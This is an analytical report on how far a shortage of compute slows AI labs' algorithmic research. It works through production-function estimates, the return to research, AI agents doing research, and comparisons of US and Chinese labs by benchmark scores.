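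### What published innovations took to develop

Past discoveries also give an idea of how much compute research needs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. Where the original paper included enough detail, he estimated the total compute of its experiments and the combined speed of the chips they ran on.

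| Innovation | Purpose | Compute (FLOP) | Chip speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | Network design | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Stabilizes training | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up attention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

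A single H100 running at 25% utilization could do all the training runs in the Transformer paper in about 45 hours. The innovation that gained most from scale was thus one of those that took less compute to find, even though its full value became clear only in much larger models. Testing ZeRO at all required the equivalent of about 50 H100s, though it didn't require training a model to the end, because the method leaves the results of the arithmetic unchanged. A quarter of the innovations took negligible compute.

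Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations could have been developed under a cap on compute. About half would have been possible if each project were limited to the compute OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019. The same was true of a limit of eight H100s per project. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which probably already have enough hardware. He says his method overstates the effect of a cap, since researchers could run their chips for longer or use smaller tests.

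The conclusion about export controls doesn't follow from the catalogue. Barnett checks whether each innovation fits under the cap by itself, but a lab has to fit all its experiments into one budget. The catalogue also leaves out failed ideas, unpublished early trials and the later work of checking that a method still helps in large models. Barnett therefore calls his figures a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, though not on what they needed, because they might have managed with less. He excludes post-training and can't see the innovations that closed labs keep secret. He also gives every innovation equal weight, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they measured to the Transformer alone.

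The compute needed for an innovation has also grown quickly, by about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed negligible compute. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and roughly 1,000 H100s. A lab with 20,000 H100s, about what Liang said DeepSeek had, could do that much computation in under three days at 25% utilization if it did nothing else. But if only one idea in 20 works and each failure takes as much compute as a success, each innovation would occupy all 20,000 chips for nearly seven weeks, and the lab could make about eight a year.

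## Models of how research depends on compute and people

A lab that loses chips still has its researchers, who can plan experiments more carefully, learn more from each one and skip those with little promise. How much research the lab loses depends on how far this extra thought can replace the missing compute. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs yields. Since 2025, several have applied one to AI labs, mostly to study what happens when AI systems take over researchers' work and labour becomes plentiful while compute stays fixed. The same formula also covers a chip shortage, in which compute changes instead of labour.

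### What a tenfold cut leaves

The usual formula is

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each scaled to equal 1 before the cut. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1−α). When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a lab with enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits output no matter how much of the other the lab has.

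The table shows what happens to a lab that loses nine tenths of its experiment compute and keeps all its researchers.

| σ | Output left if α = 1/2 | Output left if α = 2/3 | Researchers needed to restore output (α = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 30% | 2.8 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 22% | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 18% | 14% | no number is enough |
| near 0 | 10% | 10% | no number is enough |

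At σ = 0.5, even unlimited staff would raise output only from 18% to 20%.

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, sets α at one half because labs evidently want more of both inputs, since they pay top researchers very high salaries and their researchers keep asking for compute. Spending gives a firmer basis for estimating α, which equals compute's share of research spending if a lab divides its budget to get the most research for its money. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put that share at 59% to 75%. The lower figure uses OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. The higher figure counts only research staff but includes their pay in stock and a broader set of R&D spending. Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent $4.5 billion on research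 compute outside final training runs would give 87% with the same $700 million for salaries, though this leaves out pay in stock.

The effect of a small cut in compute depends almost entirely on α, since losing 1% of compute lowers output by about α%. Even when a lab loses half its compute, σ makes little difference. With α = 1/2, output falls to 73% of the original at σ = 2 and 67% at σ = 0.5. The value of σ matters much more when the cut is large, as it is for a lab with a tenth of its rivals' chips.

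### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for leading AI labs in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and they describe their estimate as the first. (An intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.) Their data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek.

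The method relies on changes in prices. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will use more compute per researcher, and the shift will be larger the more easily compute replaces people. With w for average pay and p for the price of compute,

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay over the decade, and the labs used far more of it per employee. The slope came out at 2.58, which makes the inputs strong substitutes. With α = 1/2, a tenfold cut in compute would leave 46% of research output.

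Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that experiments have to grow with the models. If only tests near the size of a lab's largest models are informative, the input that matters is K/F, where F is the compute of the lab's training runs. This changes which input was getting cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute becomes ten times cheaper while models grow a thousandfold. Each near-frontier test then costs a hundred times as much. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the price of such a test rose faster than pay, yet the labs spent a growing share of their money on compute, so they probably couldn't easily replace it with researchers. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, where a tenfold cut in K/F leaves only 10% of output.

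The data are not enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experiment compute at most labs, so they used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This assumption fixes K/F, the number of near-frontier tests, at one third, although the second version was meant to measure how labs respond when those tests become expensive. Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

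Since K is always a third of F, and the second regression already controls for F, relative prices can explain only the number of employees. The estimate of −0.10 therefore shows that headcount hardly responded to relative prices once training compute is held constant, and it provides no separate information about experiments. The first estimate has a related weakness, because its measure of research compute per employee is the compute of released models per employee, divided by three.

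The other data are thin too. The main regressions use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years that Whitfill and Wu list add up to 25. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and sites such as Glassdoor. Whitfill and Wu report that their results hold qualitatively in every variation they tried. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first version gave 0.89, which makes compute and labour complements by their definition. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it gave 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so a value below 1 would be unsurprising.

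The method is also harder to apply to chip shortages because it assumes that each lab can buy as much compute as it wants at the going rental price. Export controls may prevent DeepSeek from doing so, in which case its compute per employee reflects what it could get rather than what it would have chosen. None of the four labs lost most of its compute during the period, so applying the estimates to such a loss means extrapolating from years of growth.

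Even a reliable estimate of σ near 0 would not settle how much a compute-poor lab loses, because that also depends on whose training compute F measures. In the second version, F is the lab's own. A lab that shrinks its experiments and its final runs by the same factor keeps K/F unchanged, so the formula predicts no loss of research output. Lab B does this when it tests everything at a tenth of the size. If the lab wants methods that work at the scale of the leading labs, the relevant ratio uses their F instead, and the lab can run only a tenth as many useful tests.

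### Arguments from the history of the field

In the debate about σ, a commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out that compute for AI experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the number of people at the frontier had grown by three or four. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become so scarce that more of the other was nearly useless. Labs should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips became cheaper, but they didn't.

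Another commenter replied that growth in the two inputs proves little by itself, because compute also became much cheaper relative to labour, and labs would have bought more of it under almost any σ. The evidence that matters is how strongly labs responded to the change in price, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate.

Davidson accepted the first objection for raw compute. He concluded that ρ should be above −0.2, which means σ above 0.83. With α = 1/2, a tenfold cut in compute would then leave at least 28% of output. But he thought the objection was weaker against the version that counts near-frontier experiments. A lab's supply of such experiments hasn't grown by many orders of magnitude, and he guessed that it had shrunk a little, because labs enlarged their training runs faster than their total compute. If he is right, the constant ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data is also wrong, though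 he wasn't confident about this.

The commenter also imagined a company with all of OpenAI's chips but staff who think ten times more slowly. A low σ implies that this company would have no use for more chips, because its staff couldn't keep up with the ones they had. Davidson found that implausible. Slow researchers could still have computers search through many designs automatically, or run every test at full scale instead of working out which smaller tests would be enough.

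This points to a flaw in the formula, which treats compute and researchers symmetrically. If researchers can't replace compute in the formula, compute can't replace researchers either, but real research may not work that way. The commenter suggested a model in which more compute always speeds up progress, while the gain from more labour eventually levels off. A lab with many chips and few people could then still do well, but a compute-poor lab with excellent researchers could not. Compute-poor labs need to know how well people can replace chips, and data from labs that were adding compute quickly would mostly measure substitution in the other direction.

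An experiment could directly measure how research depends on compute and people. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that labs randomly vary both compute and staff, or use AI agents in place of some staff to save money. Its cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

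The survey would probably fail as worded. With α = 1/2, doubling compute alone raises output by 46% at σ = 2, 41% at σ = 1 and 33% at σ = 0.5, and no manager can judge research output that finely. Asking about losing 90% of compute would work better, because the answers would range from 43% of current output down to 10%.

### Slower research against a smaller final run

Claim (c), that slower algorithmic progress costs a lab more than smaller final runs do, needs a second formula, to turn research into better methods. Economists who study AI progress mostly use some version of

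Ȧ/A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of a lab's methods. If A doubles, the lab needs half the training compute for the same capability. Ȧ/A is the growth rate of A, R is research input (the Y of the earlier formula), and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much faster progress becomes when R increases, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve.

When R grows steadily, A eventually does too, which requires R^λ and A^β to grow at the same rate. A is then proportional to R^r, where r = λ/β is called the return to research. If a lab's research input falls permanently to a tenth of what it would have been, its methods end up 10^r times less efficient. Using a tenth of the compute for the final run causes a loss of exactly a factor of ten in the same unit. Claim (c) therefore holds in the long run if r is greater than 1, because the loss from slower research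 is then greater than a factor of ten.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan is Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI.) At those values, a tenfold cut in research input makes methods 16 to 79 times less efficient, so claim (c) would hold by a wide margin. That comparison does not appear in these works, but it follows from their formula if the lab learns nothing from other labs' results and the cut lasts long enough.

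However, a tenfold cut in compute reduces research input tenfold only if researchers can't replace any of the missing compute. The next table combines the two formulas, with α = 1/2. Each entry is the factor by which methods end up less efficient after a tenfold cut in experiment compute.

| σ | r = 0.96 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 26 |
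| near 0 | 9.1 | 16 | 79 |

Only three of the twelve entries exceed ten, but the result is sensitive to α. If compute has a weight of two thirds, as OpenAI's spending suggests, every entry in the last column exceeds ten, and the entry for σ = 0.5 and r = 1.2 slightly exceeds it. No entry in the column for r = 0.96 exceeds ten with either weight. Claim (c) therefore depends at least as much on r as on σ.

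### How well anyone knows the return to research

Chan and colleagues take the range of 1.2 to 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill, who define r as λ/β in the same law of motion. For these estimates, Ho and Whitfill measured research input by the number of published papers in each field, rather than by a combination of compute and labour. Using papers alone attributes to researchers whatever progress came from growth in experiment compute, which makes r look too high.

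Ho and Whitfill also give figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 that avoid this problem. On a path of steady growth, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. In logarithmic units, efficiency grew by 1.1 a year (about threefold), OpenAI's compute by 1.3 and its staff by 0.85. Giving compute a weight of 0.67,

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

which is the first column of the table. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* arrives at about 1 in a similar way, assuming that efficiency, staff and experiment compute all tripled each year. At r = 1 and σ near 0, a tenfold cut costs exactly as much as a final run a tenth the size.

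Both calculations rely on an uncertain figure for the growth of efficiency. The same paper lists estimates from 2.5-fold a year, for pretraining at the frontier, to tenfold a year, for all stages of training together. If research input triples each year, those imply an r between 0.8 and 2.1. Published estimates of r are no more precise. For language models, the central value is 1.89 and the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so the loss from a tenfold cut in research input could range from 12-fold to over 1,600-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates for several fields, including 0.83 for computer chess.

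These estimates of r could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues note that they come from years when compute grew rapidly, so they may credit better methods with gains that bigger training runs made possible, especially for innovations that help more at scale. That would make r too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements in post-training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill add that OpenAI's staff and chips are only part of the input, because its researchers also use ideas from universities, where budgets have probably grown more slowly. Counting universities would lower the estimated growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r.

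### How long the loss takes to build up

The example of Lab A and Lab B assumed that the poorer lab's methods keep improving at a lower but steady rate. If that rate is √3 times (about 1.7 times) a year instead of 3 times, the gap reaches tenfold after about 4.2 years.

The formula for Ȧ/A gives a different path. A lab that falls behind has more easy ideas left to find, so its growth gradually recovers and the gap levels off. Averaging the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite gives a β of about 1. With β = 1 and a rich lab whose methods triple in efficiency each year, the gap after t years is

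1 ÷ (c + (1 − c) × 3^(−t))

where c is 1 divided by the long-run gap. For the three entries above ten in the table, the gap reaches tenfold after 2.2 to 2.9 years. At σ = 1 and r = 1.2, the poor lab is three times less efficient after two years, but the gap never exceeds four. A cut that halves the growth rate at first, as in the √3 example, would end in a gap of only two.

The separate estimates of λ and β are unreliable. Ho and Whitfill say that the data are too limited to estimate either one well, and that earlier work produced values of λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. If the true value of β is much smaller than 1, the gap grows for longer and ends up larger. The steady-rate calculation is the extreme case, in which ideas never get harder to find.

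### When AI agents do the research

AI agents that write code and run experiments are making research labour cheaper. This has two opposing effects on labs with little compute if compute and people are substitutes, but only one effect if they are complements.

Suppose first that agents give every lab ten times as much research labour and use none of the chips needed for experiments. An extra unit of experiment compute then becomes more valuable whatever the value of σ, because there are more people and agents with ideas to test. Its value rises by a factor of 2.1 at σ = 2 and 3.3 at σ = 0.5. Whether the agents help or hurt a compute-poor lab relative to its rival depends on σ. With α = 1/2, a lab with a tenth of its rival's experiment compute and the same labour starts with 43% of its rival's research output at σ = 2, and agents raise this share to 70%. The share stays at 32% at σ = 1 and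 falls from 18% to 11% at σ = 0.5.

In practice agents also run on chips. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but OpenAI didn't give the share itself. As agents take over research, compute supplies the labour as well as the experiments. A lab with a tenth of its rival's chips then has a tenth of both inputs, and its research output is 10% of its rival's at every value of σ, because the formula assumes that output scales in proportion when both inputs do. The loss from a tenfold cut would be the bottom row of the earlier table, 9 to 79 times. A compute-poor lab could avoid part of this loss by renting agents that run on someone else's chips, if the seller allows their use for AI research.

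Economists disagree about how far labour can grow before experiments become the limit. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. If experiment compute stayed fixed, unlimited labour would only double research output at σ = 0.5, while Davidson calculates that it would speed progress up about 30-fold at ρ = −0.2. Ho and Whitfill consider σ = 1 with compute's weight at about two thirds, where extra labour has only a third of the effect it would have if compute grew with it. That lowers all their central estimates of r below 1, the level at which automated research could keep accelerating by itself.

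Other models do not vary experiment compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes it as an input but holds it constant, and Tadepalli states that his model leaves it out. His baseline σ of 0.61, which describes how well one research task can replace another, comes from a model of AI automation. He notes that the values in such models draw on estimates of how well capital and labour replace each other in the wider economy. Nobody has shown that the same value applies to compute and researchers at AI labs. If it did, a tenfold cut in compute would leave 21% of research output with α = 1/2.

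Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls it inconclusive. Neither adds new data on σ. Both rely on Whitfill and Wu, who also co-wrote the second paper, so the two assessments are not independent.

Better algorithms might relieve the shortage by reducing the compute that experiments need. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that algorithmic improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so labs could keep speeding them up. Chan and colleagues point out that this doesn't help in Whitfill and Wu's second version. If a new method halves the compute needed for both an experiment and a final run, a lab that uses the freed compute to train a larger model also needs larger experiments, so K/F doesn't change. A lab that keeps its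 models the same size does benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that labs with a lasting shortage of compute would look for methods that make better use of small training runs. Labs have had little reason to look for such methods while compute was growing fast.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, directly measured how much agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly, as the agents spent more money. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off once spending on a run reached the low thousands of dollars. METR estimates that human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents' spending covered their running costs and the GPUs for their experiments, so more money would have bought more experiments. The agents seem to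 have run short of good ideas before they ran short of compute, although this evidence comes from a single run on a task where each experiment is cheap.

Agents could also reduce the demand for experiments if they become good at judging ideas in advance. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were, in some situations, more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

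## Whether labs with larger research budgets discover more

If claim (b) is right, a lab with more experiment compute should discover more than an otherwise similar lab with less. No two labs are otherwise similar, but their compute varies enough that a strong effect should still be visible in their records. The richest Western labs differ in compute by a factor of nearly three, and most Chinese labs have far less than any of them.

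### Measuring what a lab discovers

Every available measure of discovery is biased. Counting papers works for universities, but leading labs keep their most valuable methods secret, so a lab can have an excellent year of research and publish little. Lists of notable innovations also omit secret methods, and they over-represent ideas that became famous, often because a rich lab applied them on a large scale.

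Benchmark scores do reflect secret methods, but they also rise when a lab simply trains with more compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this formula to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

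ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the score and C is the training compute. The period effect captures methods that the whole field adopted, and the developer effect captures what one company does better than others with the same compute. Ten times the compute raises a model's score from 50% to 69%.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which is probably too high. They estimate that training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. By their own rule (6 × parameters × tokens), training Llama 2 70B on two trillion tokens took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Even the high ends of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's final run, at 25% utilization, give only about 420 times as much. An overestimate of that size would lead them to credit compute with gains that came from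 better methods. It would also explain why GPT-4.5 looks inefficient in their results compared with OpenAI's other models.

The developer effects come closest to measuring each lab's research, but they are hard to believe as a measure of its quality. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft gets 60.5 times as much, which would implausibly make Microsoft's research 26 times as good as DeepSeek's. Microsoft released many small models in those years, and Mertens and colleagues find weak evidence that developers of small models look more efficient. Even after allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, so a single release is weak evidence of how good a lab's research is.

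### Five labs with a lot of compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table lists each lab's best scores, from Epoch AI's data to mid-August 2026, alongside Epoch AI's estimates of the lab's compute.

| Lab | Compute at end of 2025, million H100 equivalents (90% interval) | Best ECI score in 2025 | Best ECI score in 2026, to mid-August |
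|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 157.1 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 150.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 155.2 (Muse Spark 1.2) |
| xAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 146.9 (Grok 4) | 156.2 (Grok 4.6) |

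The compute figures include chips that serve users. The scores are estimates too, mostly with a margin of two or three points either way.

In 2025 the order of the labs by score matches their order by compute, except that Meta and xAI are swapped. Only five of the 120 possible orders would match at least this well. But the intervals for the first four labs overlap, so their true order by compute is uncertain. Labs also did much of the research behind their 2025 models before they had all the chips they ended the year with. By June 2026 Anthropic had moved from third place to first by score. OpenAI retook the lead in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, though Anthropic's model did better on software engineering.

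Anthropic seems to be the clearest case of a lab succeeding with less compute. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in both 2024 and 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had the highest ECI score of any model for most of the summer of 2024. However, OpenAI had only about twice as much research compute in 2025, and the gap was closing. If both labs divided their chips as they divided their spending, Anthropic ended the year with about 720,000 H100 equivalents for research and OpenAI with about 870,000. By the economists' formula with equal weights, a lab with half the experiment compute still produces about 70% as much research. Better judgement about which experiments to run could make up a difference of that size, so Anthropic's success is only weak evidence against claim (b).

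xAI is a better test of claim (c), because it put an exceptional amount of compute into single runs. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, are 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out four weeks later and scored three points higher with about an eighth of the compute. This is what one would expect if a bigger run can't easily make up for weaker research. But OpenAI had been doing AI research for eight years longer than xAI and had invented reasoning models, so its better methods needn't have come from having more chips.

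In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, half of what xAI had at the end of 2025. A lab whose research was limited mainly by compute would be reluctant to rent out so much of it. But xAI was planning to expand its other large site, Colossus 2, to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, and Anthropic was paying up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

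Meta is the closest of the five to a lab that suddenly gained compute. In mid-2025 about half of its AI chips ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Late that year the company prioritized its AI lab, promised it "industry-leading levels of compute" and offered top researchers enormous pay. Meta's best ECI score rose by 22 points between April 2025 and August 2026, slightly faster than the frontier. But its lag in time barely shrank. Llama 4 Maverick came out seven months after the first model to reach its score, and Muse Spark 1.2 six months after. Because Meta hired researchers and added chips at the same time, it is impossible to tell from its record how much either contributed.

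### Where well-known innovations came from

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that labs with the most compute have made many of the most notable discoveries. Its examples are scaling laws, reasoning models and language models based on the Transformer, all from Google or OpenAI. Epoch acknowledges that these ideas may not have needed much compute, but considers it significant that well-resourced labs came up with them.

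The Transformer is a poor example for this argument because it took so little compute to develop. A bigger problem is that Google published the Transformer in 2017 and OpenAI published its scaling laws in 2020, before Chinese labs started on large language models in 2023, by Yao's account. Only reasoning models came late enough for today's Chinese labs to have had a chance of inventing them. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

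But DeepSeek and Moonshot have contributed several methods that other researchers use or build on:

- Multi-head latent attention (MLA), from DeepSeek, compresses what a model stores about earlier words, so the model needs less memory to handle long texts.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also from DeepSeek, has a model write several answers to the same problem and compares each with the group's average, which removes the need for a second model that predicts how well the first will do.
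- Muon is an optimizer that makes each update to a block of parameters about equally strong in every direction. Keller Jordan and collaborators devised it in 2024 for the NanoGPT competition, and Moonshot showed how to make it work in large models.
- Kimi Linear, from Moonshot, replaces attention in most of a model's layers with a form whose cost grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square.

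All four save compute or memory, so scarcity may have influenced which problems these labs chose. Epoch suggests that a shortage of compute encourages labs to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, whereas a rich lab has more to lose if a huge run fails. Xu thinks a failed large run is ruinous for a lab that can afford only a few, which would discourage such labs from taking risks. Nobody has counted how many risky projects each kind of lab takes on.

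The list makes Chinese labs look better than a full record would, because they publish so much. OpenAI may have had something as good as MLA before DeepSeek did, and outsiders would not know. Muon is the hardest case to reconcile with claim (b), because its inventors found it with very little compute. But someone still had to make it work at large scale, and Moonshot had far more chips for that than the inventors did.

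### How far behind the Chinese labs are

Every model to top the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has come from the United States. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months and 8 points behind the best closed models since January.

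At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress rather than four. The two figures can differ because labs release models weeks or months apart, so a new model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to count the lag: from the next frontier model above the trailing model's score, from the next one below it, or from a trend line. The table applies the first and last methods to Epoch AI's scores for each lab's best model up to mid-August 2026.

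| Model | Lab | Release in 2026 | ECI score | Months after first US model to match it | Months behind US trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 2 August | 156.4 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| V4 Pro, August version | DeepSeek | 13 August | 155.2 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June | 152.0 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 1 June | 147.8 | 9.8 | 11.8 |

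DeepSeek is less far behind the frontier here than the 12 to 18 months that Liang gave his investors. Kimi K3 is about level with the best models from Google, Meta and xAI, though Google's was a Flash model, one of its smaller, cheaper models. Z.ai and MiniMax had similar non-staff R&D spending in the first half of 2026, but their models are about three months apart. Factors other than budget clearly explain a good deal of the difference between labs' models.

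Government testers report similar lags. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks and one almost seven months old in a simulated attack on a company network. AISI had measured lags of six to 10 months for most of 2025. The lag may have grown again by October, when Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own cyber index, although the two organisations use different tests.

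Reports that Chinese models nearly match US ones usually rely on percentages. Caixin Global (2026) cites a 2.7% gap between the best US and Chinese models from Stanford's AI Index. How much a percentage gap matters depends on the scale. Kimi K3's ECI score is 3% below Claude Fable 5's, but that 5-point gap represents more than four months of progress.

### What a lag of months implies

A lag of several months looks too short for labs with a tenth of the compute. If leading labs' training runs grow fourfold a year and their methods become three times as efficient, their effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A lab with equally good methods but a final run a tenth the size would then be about 11 months behind. If its methods were also ten times less efficient, it would be about 22 months behind. Judged by the trend line, four of the five Chinese labs are less than nine months behind, and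 only MiniMax is roughly where its smaller runs alone would put it. On the face of it, slower research has not put these labs any further behind.

One possible answer is that the labs with the shortest lags have less than a tenfold gap in compute. Epoch's example of a tenfold gap is MiniMax and Z.ai, which have the longest lags in the table, and Alibaba probably has much more compute than either. But this can't explain DeepSeek's lag if Liang is right that it has about 20,000 GPUs. The final training runs weren't all of similar size either. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower, so by then Moonshot had much more efficient methods or better training data than OpenAI had used for GPT-5.

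But Moonshot may have made those improvements by copying published methods or distilling stronger models rather than by running its own experiments. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers optimized for and worse elsewhere, in which case the true lag is longer than the ECI shows.

Differences in talent also make the comparison harder. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. Some of the lag may therefore be due to a shortage of talent rather than chips, in which case even less of it would be due to compute. But if Chinese labs have unusually good researchers for what they pay, those researchers could be offsetting a large loss from the chip shortage.

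Successful models bring in revenue that labs can spend on compute, so compute and success can be correlated even if extra compute does nothing for research. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because customers wanted its models, and in April it signed large new contracts for chips with Amazon and Google. A comparison of labs at the end of 2026 will show that Anthropic has both excellent models and a lot of compute, but some of that compute will be a result of the models.

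The spending gap may also be too recent to have had its full effect. Anthropic's lead in research spending over MiniMax and Z.ai nearly tripled between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, so some of the research behind mid-2026 models was done when the gap was narrower. Epoch AI tentatively thinks that the overall compute gap between the US and China had changed little by April 2026, which would explain why the lag in capability had stayed roughly constant, but that the compute gap could soon widen. If it does and claim (b) is true, the Chinese lag should start to grow in 2027, unless the Chinese labs also get better at copying.

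The short lag rules out the simple claim that a lab with a tenth of the compute falls further behind every year, whatever its rivals publish or sell. Such a lab could still lose a lot by running fewer experiments if copying, distillation or better judgement makes up for most of that loss.

### Studies of GPUs and published research

Academic research has thousands of projects to compare, rather than a handful of labs. Two recent correlational studies relate the GPUs that researchers used to what they published.

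*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large models accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The number of GPUs was only modestly related to how often a paper was cited, and had no consistent relation to how many papers an institution published. The GPUs' combined speed predicted both better, especially in industry. But Hao and colleagues acknowledge that companies and universities with fast GPUs also tend to have famous researchers and good connections.

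*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion from a larger sample, 13,921 papers on language processing from 2020 to 2025. Papers that reported more GPU capacity did somewhat better on several measures of citations, but capacity explained little of the variation between papers. A small number of papers accounted for most of the GPU capacity, while citations and awards were spread much more evenly.

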